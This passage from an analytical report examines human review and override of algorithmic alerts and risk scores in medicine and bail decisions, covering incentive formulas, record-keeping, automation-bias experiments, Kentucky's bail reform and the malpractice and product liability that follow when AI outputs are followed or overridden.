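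The threat of discipline matters more than the permission. Suppose a nurse thinks there is a probability *r* that an alert is wrong. Getting approval to override costs her effort *E*. If she overrides and the alert was right, she suffers a penalty *F*, and if she obeys and the alert was wrong, she suffers *G*. Looking only at her own interests, she should override if

*r* > (*E* + *F*) / (*F* + *G*)

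If the hospital penalizes wrong overrides and wrong acceptances equally (*F* = *G* = 10, with *E* = 0.5), she should override once she is about 53% sure that the alert is wrong. If it punishes wrong overrides but barely punishes wrong acceptances (*G* = 1), she needs to be about 95% sure. If asking for approval is worse for her than obeying a wrong alert, she should never override, however certain she is. Real nurses also care about their patients, so they will override more often than this, but the rules still discourage them from overriding wrong alerts.

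In June, American Medical Association delegates backed a federal law to stop insurers, private equity firms and other outsiders from directing doctors' clinical decisions, along with whistleblower programmes for reporting violations (*Final Report of Reference Committee B*, 2026). The policy isn't specific to AI, but it would cover an insurer that ordered its doctors to follow an algorithm. It protects only physicians, so it would not have helped Beebe or Hart.

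### What a reviewer needs

To correct a wrong output, a reviewer must have time to examine the case, be able to spot the error, have the authority to change the output, and be willing to do so. If each condition is met 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones are, the reviewer corrects only 41% of errors. The *c* in the earlier formula is the product of these four probabilities.

Because the steps' success rates multiply, an employer should fix the weakest step first. Suppose staff have time to examine only 20% of cases, and each of the other three steps succeeds 90% of the time. They would then correct about 15% of errors. Training that let them recognise every error would raise this to 16%, while doubling the time available would raise it to 29%. Employers tend to choose training, probably because it's cheaper than hiring more staff.

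Time is also the easiest condition to check before a system goes live. An organization can multiply the expected number of cases by the minutes a proper review takes, then compare the result with the staff time available. If there isn't enough staff time, some cases won't get a proper review.

A person reviewing a score needs other information to judge whether it is right. In the ICO's example of a recruiter who does the job properly, the recruiter has the candidates' answers and CVs as well as the ranking. A bank clerk with only a SCHUFA score could see that it was low, but not that it was based on someone else's debt. The bank needs to secure access to such details when it negotiates the contract, because the clerk can't demand them from a supplier that treats them as secret.

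The authority to override should belong to the person who examines the case. If an institution requires a second approval, as Allegheny County did, the approver has to be available before the decision takes effect. A nurse who needs a doctor's approval has much less authority at 3 a.m., when doctors are harder to find, than at noon.

People's willingness to override a system depends largely on what happened to the last person who did. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the ICO's view at the time that reviewers must be confident they won't be penalised for overriding, and that routine agreement with the software could be a warning sign. This protection should cover appropriate overrides, including those that turn out badly, but not careless ones. It is incompatible with targets for agreeing or disagreeing with the software,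 and targets for disagreeing would only produce random overrides. A record of who changed what would help an honest employee show that an override was reasonable.

Even a good reviewer will miss some errors, so the person affected needs a way to appeal. They must know that software was involved, and the appeal has to be quick enough to matter, since a patient who wins after leaving the nursing home has already gone without care or paid for it. Someone who can look at the case afresh has to hear the appeal, because a second reviewer who sees only the same score and works under the same targets will usually reach the same answer. Staff also need their own route, and it shouldn't end with a supervisor like Hart's.

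## What should be recorded when someone overrides or accepts

A single box on a screen rarely works well both as a record of one clinician's objection and as data for improving a protocol. If the dialysis patient in Nevada had died from the fluid, Adam Hart would have wanted a note, written at the time, showing that he had objected and why. A hospital trying to fix its sepsis protocol would need different information, such as how often the alert flags dialysis patients.

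Institutions ask people to record overrides for three main purposes, and each calls for a different record:

| Purpose | When to write it | What it needs | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the person think | Before the decision takes effect | A question about this case that a reflex click can't answer | Possibly nobody |
| Letting the institution learn | At the time or soon after | The same categories for everyone, acceptances as well as overrides, and a link to what happened next | Whoever maintains the software |
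| Supplying evidence | At the time, with no later edits | Who decided, what the screen displayed and what the person knew | Reviewers, lawyers and courts |

These purposes can conflict. A doctor who expects a lawyer to read the entry will write something legally safe, which is no use to an engineer trying to find bad alerts. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) adds continuity of care as another purpose, since the next doctor also needs to know why a patient is on two drugs that interact.

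### What people put in the box

Most override reasons explain very little. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Nobody selected a reason for 37.7% of them, and the reason for another 43.3% was "physician approved override", which only repeats that an override happened. Staff typed their own explanation for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those explanations were nonsense such as "S" or "CCCC", leaving about one intelligible typed reason for every thousand overrides. Some of those were phrases like "allowed by doctor", which suggests that the person typing hadn't made the decision.

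An intelligible reason can still be untrue, and some kinds of reasons are easier to check than others. In 25.7% of the interaction overrides that Alanazi and colleagues studied, the doctor's reason was that the patient had already tolerated the combination, which a reviewer can look up. In about 60%, the doctor promised to monitor the patient or adjust the dose. A reviewer has to check later whether the doctor kept that promise. Software could do much of this work by searching for a blood test in the following days, and could remind the doctor if there wasn't one.

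A code may also be fairly reliable for one type of alert and useless for another. Rehr and colleagues checked the "Inaccurate warning" code against patient charts and found it correct for most allergy alerts but, under strict criteria, for none of the interaction alerts.

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reviewed the records of 289 sampled overrides of kidney alerts and compared how often the overrides were appropriate under each coded reason. More hospitals could do this to learn which codes usually accompany sound decisions. They still wouldn't know whether the reasons were true, because a doctor can make the right decision and then click whatever reason is at the top of the list.

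### Audit logs

Audit logs are more reliable than typed reasons in one respect, because nobody has to fill them in. A typical hospital system logs who opened which part of a patient's record, when, and what they changed. It can also log which alert appeared and which button the person clicked, if the hospital has configured it to.

Comparing the log with the notes can be awkward for the person who wrote them, for example if a doctor wrote "reviewed blood results" without opening the results page. But the log doesn't prove what the doctor knew, since someone can open a page without reading it or hear the result from a colleague by phone. Logs are best at establishing times. If the Israeli army kept a log of each approval in Lavender and released it, outsiders could check whether officers really spent 20 seconds on each name.

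In US malpractice suits, a patient's lawyers can request the log during discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. In England, a missing record can matter as much as a damaging one. In a case Berz describes, the court treated a worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise assessments. In another case, a claimant asked the court to draw a conclusion from a missing call log, but the judge refused because nobody had a duty to keep it.

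Courts can therefore hold a gap in the evidence against whoever should have filled it, without formally reversing the burden of proof. Berz argues that the same reasoning could apply to a hospital that deletes an AI system's outputs, especially if a law required it to keep them. A hospital that wants to defend its doctors has good reason to save what the software displayed and to record when it displayed no warning. It should also save the version number, because an updated model may produce a different output for the same scan.

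### What the law makes people keep

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging. Berz explains that deployers must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties along with the Act's oversight rules.

A hospital that keeps the log only for the Act's six-month minimum could delete it before the patient knows there is anything to sue over. Patients may not discover a missed tumour for a year or more, and Germany's ordinary limitation period for civil claims is three years. Other laws can require hospitals to keep the log longer.

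The Act's logging rules also mostly cover what the system did, and they don't generally require anyone to record why a person accepted or rejected an output. They go further for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified it. This makes it possible to check who verified a match, but not whether they did so separately, which the two-person rule requires.

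A 2024 US federal rule requires certified health record software to let users give feedback on evidence-based decision support, such as an ordinary drug alert. The software must be able to export that feedback along with the alert, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. This record is designed for learning, and including the action taken helps because it captures acceptances as well as overrides. The feedback requirement doesn't cover predictive models, where hospitals arguably need it more.

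In December 2025 the health department proposed cutting back much of the certification programme, including its requirements for decision support. Hospitals that rely on the feedback function would be wise to require it in their vendor contracts.

### Does having to explain improve judgement?

Experiments suggest that accountability can make a difference, but the effect depends on what people have to answer for. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, provides a baseline. She had 80 students do a simulated flying task with gauges to watch, and half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18.

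On six other events, the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted. The students followed it 3.92 times out of six on average, even though Skitka had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid wasn't. They also underestimated the aid, thinking it was about 82% accurate when it was 94% accurate. So telling people that a system makes mistakes isn't enough to make them check it.

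Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, proposed making people answer for their performance instead. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), again with students and a simulated flight. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for speed or for tracking a target did not bring the same benefit, which is a concern for employers who hold caseworkers to a daily quota but also expect careful checking.

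The result didn't clearly hold for professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on pilots of planes with computerised cockpits made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable performed better, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Pilots already answer for everyone on board, so an experimenter's request for an explanation probably adds little to their sense of accountability. Wilkins notes in a thesis on the subject that most accountability research concerns how people deal with other people, with surprisingly little on how they deal with automation.

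Psychologists also distinguish between answering for the process and answering for the outcome. A doctor who answers for the process has to show that she checked the right things and weighed them sensibly, while one who answers for the outcome is held responsible if the patient bleeds, however sensible the decision was. Lerner and Tetlock concluded in their 1999 review that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people know in advance that they will have to explain their decision process to a well-informed audience whose view they don't know.

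A process standard fits the definition of an appropriate override, which depends on what the person knew at the time. But people can learn to document a careful decision without making one. Outcomes are still useful for finding patterns across hundreds of cases, where luck mostly averages out.

None of these experiments tested a text box for entering a reason. Typing into a field that nobody reads is very different from expecting to explain yourself to a person who will ask questions.

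### Kentucky's few words

Kentucky came closer to a real test in June 2011, when it began asking judges for a reason if they departed from a default. Its pretrial officers already interviewed defendants after arrest, scored their risk with a points checklist, and phoned a judge, usually within a day, to report whether the risk was low, moderate or high. The judge then set bail in a few minutes without seeing the defendant.

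The new law kept the same score but recommended release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate score. 90% of defendants qualified, but judges had been setting such lenient terms in only 32% of cases. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, which according to Albright could be as simple as saying "flight risk" to the officer on the phone.

Albright compared defendants just below the cut-off for a high score, who got the recommendation, with those just above it, who didn't, to estimate the effect. Before the law, lenient bail was already 6.1 percentage points more common just below the cut-off. Afterwards the gap was 13.7 points, so the law added about 7.6 points to a base rate of 16%, an increase of nearly half. A more cautious estimate, which allows for judges who hadn't been using the risk levels before the law required it, is 6.2 points, or about 39%. Court data didn't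 include what the officer told the judge on each call, so Albright had to infer how often this happened.

McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that Albright attributes the increase to a shift in some of the blame for lenient decisions that go wrong, from the judge to the legislature. That is plausible, but the requirement to give a reason took effect at the same time and applied to the same defendants. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the protection judges got by following the default from the effect of the small nuisance of explaining a departure.

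The nuisance was evidently very small. American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the median judge still overruled the default about two-thirds of the time. The release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the default. Release probably rose less than the use of lenient bail because some defendants would have paid their bail and been released anyway.

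Megan Stevenson's 2018 study, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that even the modest change eroded as judges returned to their old habits, and that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with releases. Albright's data stop about two years after the reform, so they are better evidence of the initial jump than of what happened later.

The benefits also went disproportionately to white defendants. White and Black defendants had been getting lenient bail at similar rates, but the rate then rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black ones. The Intercept (2020) quotes Stevenson as saying that judges read "moderate risk" as low for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black ones. Albright found that most of the gap came from differences between judges. Judges in counties with more Black defendants followed the recommendation less, and about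 three-quarters of the gap disappeared when the analysis let each judge respond differently. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for regional trends.

These explanations call for different remedies, and a record containing only "flight risk" doesn't help anyone choose between them. The phrase could mean that the judge knew something about the defendant or disliked the policy. *Judging Risk*, a law review article on how judges use these tools, points out that criminal justice lacks standards for reviewing their use, so an appeal court would have little to test the phrase against. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four other large courts and found that they used scores strategically to manage competing pressures. A judge's stated reason may therefore be the one easiest to defend.

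Kentucky required more in some cases. For certain drug charges likely to end in probation, Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011) required judges who refused release to "document the reasons" in a written order. A 2015 bill in the Kentucky General Assembly proposed that these reasons be "specific to the defendant". That would be an improvement, because judges could not use the same phrase for every defendant.

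The state later stopped having judges decide bail in some minor cases. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) found that automatically releasing low-level arrestees without bail cut their hours in detention by 43% and raised missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points. The two policies covered different defendants, so this doesn't prove that removing an override works better than asking for a reason. But a state that wants judges to follow a default shouldn't expect a two-word spoken reason to be a sufficient requirement for overriding it.

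### When only overrides need a reason

Kentucky deliberately made the harsher decision slightly more difficult to make, and many institutions do something similar by accident. Bizcommunity's advice to South African doctors says that notes must explain why the doctor agreed or disagreed with an AI tool. But its closing checklist, which is probably the part a busy doctor will remember, mentions only recording disagreements.

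The earlier formula for the nurse can show what this does, with *r* as her probability that the alert is wrong, and *F* and *G* as her penalties for a wrong override and a wrong acceptance. Now suppose that documenting an override costs her *E*₁ and documenting an acceptance costs her *E*₂. The condition for overriding becomes

*r* > (*E*₁ − *E*₂ + *F*) / (*F* + *G*)

If *F* = *G* = 10, accepting requires no paperwork, and the override form adds a burden of 5, she has to be 75% sure that the alert is wrong before she overrides it. If documenting either choice adds a burden of 5, the threshold falls back to 50%. Only the difference between the two burdens affects her choice, though all the paperwork still takes time.

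A small extra burden on overrides can be a justified safeguard if wrongly overriding does far more harm than wrongly accepting. But the institution should choose that burden deliberately. Recording only overrides leaves it with almost no way to detect automation bias, because there is no entry to review when someone wrongly follows the software.

### Reasons for both, samples and first answers

Berz wants doctors to document how they came to accept, modify or set aside an AI output. This makes sense for a cancer diagnosis, but the time adds up quickly. Suppose a radiology department reads 400 scans a day with AI, accepts the output on 90% of them, and takes 30 seconds to write each reason. Explaining only the overrides would take 20 minutes a day. Explaining every decision would take three hours and 20 minutes, and doctors would soon write only "agree" in most entries.

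Reviewing a sample takes much less work. The department could pick overrides and acceptances at random and have a colleague examine them. If 2% of acceptances are wrong, a sample of 50 acceptances has about a 64% chance of including at least one wrong one, and a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance. The research on accountability suggests that staff should know in advance that any case might be reviewed, but not which ones will be. Sampling provides weaker evidence, since a patient's lawyer will ask about one particular scan, which the department probably didn't sample.

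A third option is to have people record their own judgement before they see the output. Whether or not this makes them more accurate, it is the only one of the three options that shows the institution whether the software changed the decision. Chanda and colleagues needed doctors' initial written answers to count how many doctors abandoned a right one. Drug alerts need no extra step, because the original order already records the doctor's first judgement. When a Kentucky judge heard the risk level during the call, there was no record of the judge's own prior judgement.

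Recording a first answer takes time, and a pilot with seconds to act can't do it and has to explain the decision afterwards. Doctors may also dislike creating evidence that they were right before the computer's advice changed their minds. A hospital needs that evidence to measure automation bias, so it could agree not to use first answers for discipline, though it can't promise that a court will never see them.

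For frequent, low-stakes alerts, automatic logs and a random sample are probably enough. For a detention, a denied benefit or a serious diagnosis, it is worth taking a minute to record the person's first judgement and a short reason for accepting or overriding the AI's recommendation.

### A useful entry and an empty one

Suppose a doctor overrides the Philadelphia warfarin alert for a patient with *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. INR is a blood test of how slowly the patient's blood clots. A useful entry might read:

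> Needs this antibiotic for Pneumocystis; can't tolerate the alternatives. INR 2.4 today. Warfarin cut by 30%, repeat INR ordered for Thursday. Pharmacist told.

The doctor can't write this without looking at the INR, so writing it prompts at least one real check. The hospital can count how often *Pneumocystis* is the reason and see whether Thursday's test was done. If the patient bleeds, reviewers can judge the decision on what the doctor knew.

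An empty entry would be:

> Will monitor.

The entry doesn't mention what the doctor will monitor, when, or why the patient needs the drug. It would fit nearly every patient in the building, which is a quick sign that an entry is empty. A doctor who accepts the alert could also write a specific entry in one line, such as "Still on warfarin, switched antibiotic". The software should add the alert's wording, its version and the time automatically, so doctors don't have to type what the computer already has.

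## Who is liable after an output is followed or overridden

Suppose a doctor overrides the Philadelphia warfarin alert, entering only "will monitor", and the patient has a serious bleed. The patient could sue the doctor, the hospital, the software maker or all three. Each claim requires different proof, so the patient may have a good case against several or none of them.

### What the patient has to prove

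In an ordinary US malpractice case, the patient has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor's conduct fell below the standard of care, that this caused an injury, and that the injury did real damage. Each of these has to be more likely than not. The doctor's intentions don't matter, whereas a soldier's intentions do in most war crimes cases.

Doctors clearly owe their patients a duty of care, so most arguments are about the standard of care and causation. The court asks what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done, and each side usually calls an expert to answer. An expert could reasonably say that a patient with *Pneumocystis* needed both drugs. But a competent doctor would also have cut the warfarin dose or ordered a blood test, so one who wrote "will monitor" and ordered nothing would struggle to defend that decision.

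The patient must also show that the combination caused the bleed, since people on warfarin sometimes bleed anyway. The study cited in the first section found about five times as many admissions for bleeding among patients who took the antibiotic. If that is right, about four in five bleeds among such patients wouldn't have happened without it, so it more likely than not caused any given bleed. But the study's confidence interval went as low as a doubling. In that case, the antibiotic would account for exactly half of the bleeds, and the patient would need other evidence to win.

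### Eight ways a recommendation can turn out

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) sets out when a doctor who uses AI would be liable under US law. In its example, a doctor asks an AI system what dose of a chemotherapy drug to give a woman with ovarian cancer. The scenarios vary by whether the system recommends the standard dose or a much higher one, whether that advice is right for this patient, and whether the doctor follows it.

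| | AI recommends | For this patient, the advice is | Doctor | Patient | Doctor probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard dose | Right | Follows | Does well | No |
| 2 | Standard dose | Right | Rejects | Harmed | Yes |
| 3 | Standard dose | Wrong | Follows | Harmed | No |
| 4 | Standard dose | Wrong | Rejects | Does well | No |
| 5 | Nonstandard dose | Right | Follows | Does well | No |
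| 6 | Nonstandard dose | Right | Rejects | Harmed | No |
| 7 | Nonstandard dose | Wrong | Follows | Harmed | Yes |
| 8 | Nonstandard dose | Wrong | Rejects | Does well | No |

Four of the patients do well and have no grounds to sue. For the other four, liability depends only on the dose the doctor gave, whatever the AI advised. Doctors who gave the standard dose (rows 3 and 6) are not liable, and those who gave another dose (rows 2 and 7) are.

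A doctor who wants to avoid being sued should therefore give the standard dose every time and use the AI only to confirm it. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the paper as calling this the "safest" approach, and Gerke gave the same advice to Medical Economics (2025) six years later. This is safest for the doctor, but the patient in row 6 is harmed because her doctor ignored good advice. A tool that personalises treatment is most valuable when the standard dose is wrong for a patient, but that is also when the law discourages doctors from following it.

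If following AI becomes part of the standard of care, the doctor in row 7 would gain a defence, and the doctor in row 6 might become liable. Price and colleagues expected doctors to gain the defence well before they faced the liability, according to HealthExec. One likely reason is that US courts generally accept a treatment that a respectable minority of doctors uses. The doctor in row 7 can therefore use this defence once such a minority follows the AI, while the doctor in row 6 can use it until hardly any doctors still give the old dose.

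Doctors may therefore have a period in which they are fairly safe from liability whether they follow or override an AI output, and it will come at different times in different specialties. Medical Economics (2025) reports on focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, who didn't yet see AI as part of the standard of care, though many expected it to become part of it.

The table works best for treatments with a recognised standard dose. It's less helpful for diagnosis, because there is no standard answer to whether a scan shows a bleed. The question is then how carefully the radiologist looked and whether a flag from the software should have made them look harder.

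### How mock jurors judge a rejected recommendation

In the United States, lay jurors decide whether a doctor was negligent if the case reaches a jury. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how jurors might react to the cases in the four harmful rows. In March 2020, they gave each participant one version of the ovarian cancer story and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Of the 2,060 people who finished, they excluded about a third, mostly for failing comprehension checks, and analysed 1,356.

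Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Higher scores mean participants found the doctor more reasonable.

| Row | Doctor's decision | Liable, according to Price and colleagues? | Rating in 2020 | Rating in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Followed standard advice | No | 5.77 | 5.45 |
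| 7 | Followed nonstandard advice | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| 6 | Rejected nonstandard advice | No | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| 2 | Rejected standard advice | Yes | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In the 2020 survey, participants rated the doctor in row 7 slightly higher than the doctor in row 6, the opposite of what the legal analysis predicts. In the 2023 survey, the two ratings were statistically equivalent. Participants in both surveys judged the doctor in row 2 most harshly, whose decision departed from both the standard of care and the AI's recommendation.

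Tacconelli and colleagues describe their result as a replication, and the general pattern was the same. But the gap between following and rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7, so the later participants were much more forgiving of overrides. That doesn't fit the idea that people will punish overrides more as AI becomes familiar, although two surveys aren't enough to establish a trend.

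The researchers also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians were more lenient than laypeople overall, but they too preferred a doctor who followed standard advice (6.03) to one who rejected it (5.31). They were volunteers from four academic hospitals and may not judge colleagues as experienced court experts would.

Because the patient came to harm in every version, doctors who followed the AI had always followed wrong advice, and those who rejected it had always rejected correct advice. Participants never saw an override that saved a patient. Real jurors rarely see one either, since patients who do well don't sue. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, overrides fixed 50 errors and introduced 45, but only the 45 new errors could lead to lawsuits.

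In *Irène Buvat and Ken Herrmann Talk with Alexander Stremitzer, Kevin Tobia*, an interview about the first experiment, Stremitzer points out that a doctor with strong reason to think the AI is wrong should still reject its advice, because avoiding the harm also avoids the lawsuit. Suppose the AI's advice has a 30% chance of injuring the patient and the doctor's own choice has a 10% chance. If the doctor would lose 40% of cases after following the AI and 70% after rejecting it, the overall risk of losing a case is 12% for following and 7% for rejecting. At those loss rates, rejecting the advice is legally safer whenever it cuts the chance of injury by more than about 43%.

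### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a 2025 experiment on diagnosis by Michael Bernstein and colleagues. They gave each of 1,334 people a malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. Each case had five versions. One didn't mention AI. In the other four, the AI had either found the problem or missed it too, and participants either learned its error rate or didn't.

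In the brain bleed case, 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was used. The share was 50% when the AI also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI found it. So a radiologist who overrode a correct flag looked much worse to participants than one who made the same mistake without AI.

Blaming a radiologist who dismissed the software's warning isn't unreasonable, but the value of a warning depends on how often it is false. If most of a system's flags are false alarms, as with the hypothetical sepsis model in section five, dismissing one is a normal part of the job. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants who learned the AI's error rate judged radiologists less harshly for disagreeing with it.

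Telling participants the AI's error rates also helped radiologists who had agreed with it. When the AI had missed the bleed too and participants knew how often its "normal" results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient. A hospital that has measured its system's error rates can therefore help its doctors in court, whether they followed the system or overrode it.

In March 2026, the same team published a second experiment in *Nature Health*, again about the brain bleed. As AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case, a patient arrived with stroke symptoms, the AI flagged the scan as abnormal, and the radiologist disagreed. The treating doctor then gave a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleed worse and caused permanent brain damage.

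In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with the flag. Of the 142 people who saw the single-read version, 106 (74.7%) found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care. In the double-read version, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did, close to the level without AI in the earlier experiment. With samples this small, the true difference could be from about 11 to 33 percentage points.

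In the double-read version, the radiologist both looked twice and made a first judgement without the AI, so it's unclear which of these impressed people. Neither helped the patient, since the radiologist missed the bleed both times. The experiments on diagnosis also provided little evidence that judging first without the AI improves accuracy. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading for legal protection and use up its radiologists' time without improving diagnosis.

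Neither experiment tested a radiologist who accepts a false flag. Accepting one could leave a stroke patient without a needed drug, but in many cases it would lead only to an unnecessary scan, which few people sue over. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that disagreeing with AI is already so risky for radiologists that they have an incentive not to, and that this leads to extra tests and anxiety for patients.

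### What these experiments leave out

Real jurors hear experts from both sides, who would probably disagree about how much weight the AI deserved. They also see the witnesses, hear the judge's instructions and argue with each other, none of which happens in an online survey. Most malpractice claims settle or fail before reaching a jury, but lawyers negotiate settlements partly by guessing what a jury would do.

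Group decisions could also widen the differences seen in individual judgments. If each of 12 jurors independently has a 75% chance of siding with the patient, there is about a 95% chance that most of them will do so on a first vote. If each juror's chance is 53%, the chance of a majority is about 47%. The experiments on brain bleeds could therefore understate how much a second reading would help a radiologist in court. But a good expert witness might remove the difference. These results are decent evidence of which way people's instincts lean, but they can't predict verdict rates.

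### Claims against the hospital

US hospitals are usually liable for their employees' negligence. Many hospital doctors are independent contractors, but a patient may still have a claim against the hospital if it presented the doctor as part of its own staff. Either kind of claim fails if the doctor wasn't negligent.

A patient can also argue that the hospital itself was careless. American hospitals have a duty to check that doctors are competent before letting them practise there, and to check again periodically. A patient could argue that the hospital had a similar duty to find out how well a diagnostic tool worked on its own patients before buying it. A claim that the hospital should have supervised every use of the tool is much less likely to succeed, because courts have been reluctant to require such supervision even for human doctors.

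*Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, an older case about defective jaw implants, suggests how courts might respond. A New Mexico appeal court refused to hold the hospital strictly liable for an implant that the treating doctor had selected. It left open whether the hospital had a duty to investigate the implant's safety, but thought such a duty would be unwise if it only duplicated the FDA's work. Both points are weaker for AI tools, because management usually chooses them and the FDA never reviews some of them.

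Hospitals can also be negligent in how they maintain software. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) describes a case in which patients accused an Atlanta hospital of failing to update a surgical microscope's software. The patients could sue for ordinary negligence instead of medical malpractice.

Override logs could become important evidence in such claims. If a hospital's records show that doctors dismiss a certain alert 97% of the time, the hospital would have a hard time arguing that it expected the alert to keep patients safe.

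### Claims against the maker

US product liability law recognises three kinds of defect. A design defect affects every copy of a product, a manufacturing defect makes one copy differ from the design, and a warning defect means the maker didn't tell users about a risk. An AI system that nobody tested on Black patients might have a design defect, and also a warning defect if the label omits the lack of testing.

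American courts have often been unwilling to apply these rules to software, because it isn't a tangible object and because a doctor makes the final decision. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, some of them outside medicine. The medical cases fell into three groups:

- Software that manages care or resources. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court allowed a claim that a confusing screen had led doctors to think they had scheduled a medication when they hadn't.
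- Software that doctors consult. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, a heart-screening program classified a young man with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", and he died weeks later.
- Software inside devices. In one case, a mistake in reprogramming an infusion pump gave a patient a fatal dose of morphine.

*Sampson* is the clearest example of an output that somebody should perhaps have overridden. The court let the case against the doctors proceed on the allegation that they should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. The right to override, which exposed the doctors to this claim, helped the developer that produced the error avoid liability, because its licence left the final decision to doctors (see section two).

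A patient can lose claims against both the software's maker and the doctor. Claims against the maker often fail because the patient can't identify a specific design flaw, and showing that the software gave a wrong answer isn't enough. It is also hard to prove that the doctor should have known the output was unreliable, since the same model can work well for one group of patients and badly for another.

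FDA review sometimes blocks claims under state law, but usually not claims over AI devices. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that passing the FDA's strictest review blocks claims over a device's safety. In 1996 the Court had allowed claims over a device that the FDA had cleared because it was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Nearly all AI devices have reached the market through this easier route.

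We can't estimate how often patients win from the 51 decisions, because most claims never produce a published decision. Many of the decisions also concern ordinary software, and Mello and Guha found that courts don't seem to distinguish it from AI. Contracts may matter more than precedents for now. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate terms under which the developer pays for errors in the model's output and the hospital pays for misusing it.

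A few makers accept liability voluntarily. The maker of one system that screens for diabetic eye disease carries malpractice insurance and takes responsibility for injuries the system causes. This makes sense for software that works without a specialist, because no doctor is there to override it.

### The TruDi lawsuits

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, the company that sold it, announced in October 2021 that it had added AI to the system. Two patients in Texas, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, later had strokes after operations that used TruDi, and both are suing.

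Ralph and Fernihough allege that the AI contributed to their injuries. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436*, Ralph alleges that TruDi gave the surgeon incorrect information about the position of his instruments, and that this contributed to an injury to her carotid artery, the main artery to the brain. Fernihough, whose operation was in May 2023, makes a similar allegation, according to the database's *Incident 1528*.

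These allegations are unproven, and Reuters could not independently verify them (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*). Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence linking the AI to the injuries. Acclarent says it only distributed TruDi and didn't design or manufacture it, according to Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026).

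Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket* cites Reuters' finding that the device had eight reported malfunctions in about three years before AI was added, and at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. These counts are hard to compare because they don't account for the number of operations, and only the second includes adverse events. FDA reports can also be incomplete and aren't designed to establish what caused an injury.

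One software problem is better documented. According to an FDA recall record, when surgeons used certain versions of TruDi's software with certain curettes (scraping instruments), the screen could show the tip in the wrong place. The record does not establish that AI caused the error or that the error affected Ralph or Fernihough.

If the patients prove that the display was wrong, a jury may still have to decide whether a competent surgeon would have noticed. A surgeon can override a navigation screen only if something else contradicts it, such as the view through the camera. Modern Diplomacy also reports that the surgeon in Fernihough's operation had been a consultant for Acclarent since 2014 and had received over $550,000. Jurors would probably want to know this, although it doesn't show that he trusted the system too much.

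### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European patients will soon find it easier to pursue claims like these against the maker. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 directive. The new directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product, whether it comes on a device or through the cloud. The main exception is free and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially. The Medical Protection Society wants Britain to adopt similar rules.

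The patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not negligence. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A wrong output isn't automatically a defect, because nobody can expect a diagnostic tool to be right every time. The patient might have more success arguing that the tool was much less accurate than the maker claimed, or that its design encouraged doctors to approve outputs without checking them.

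The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If a patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

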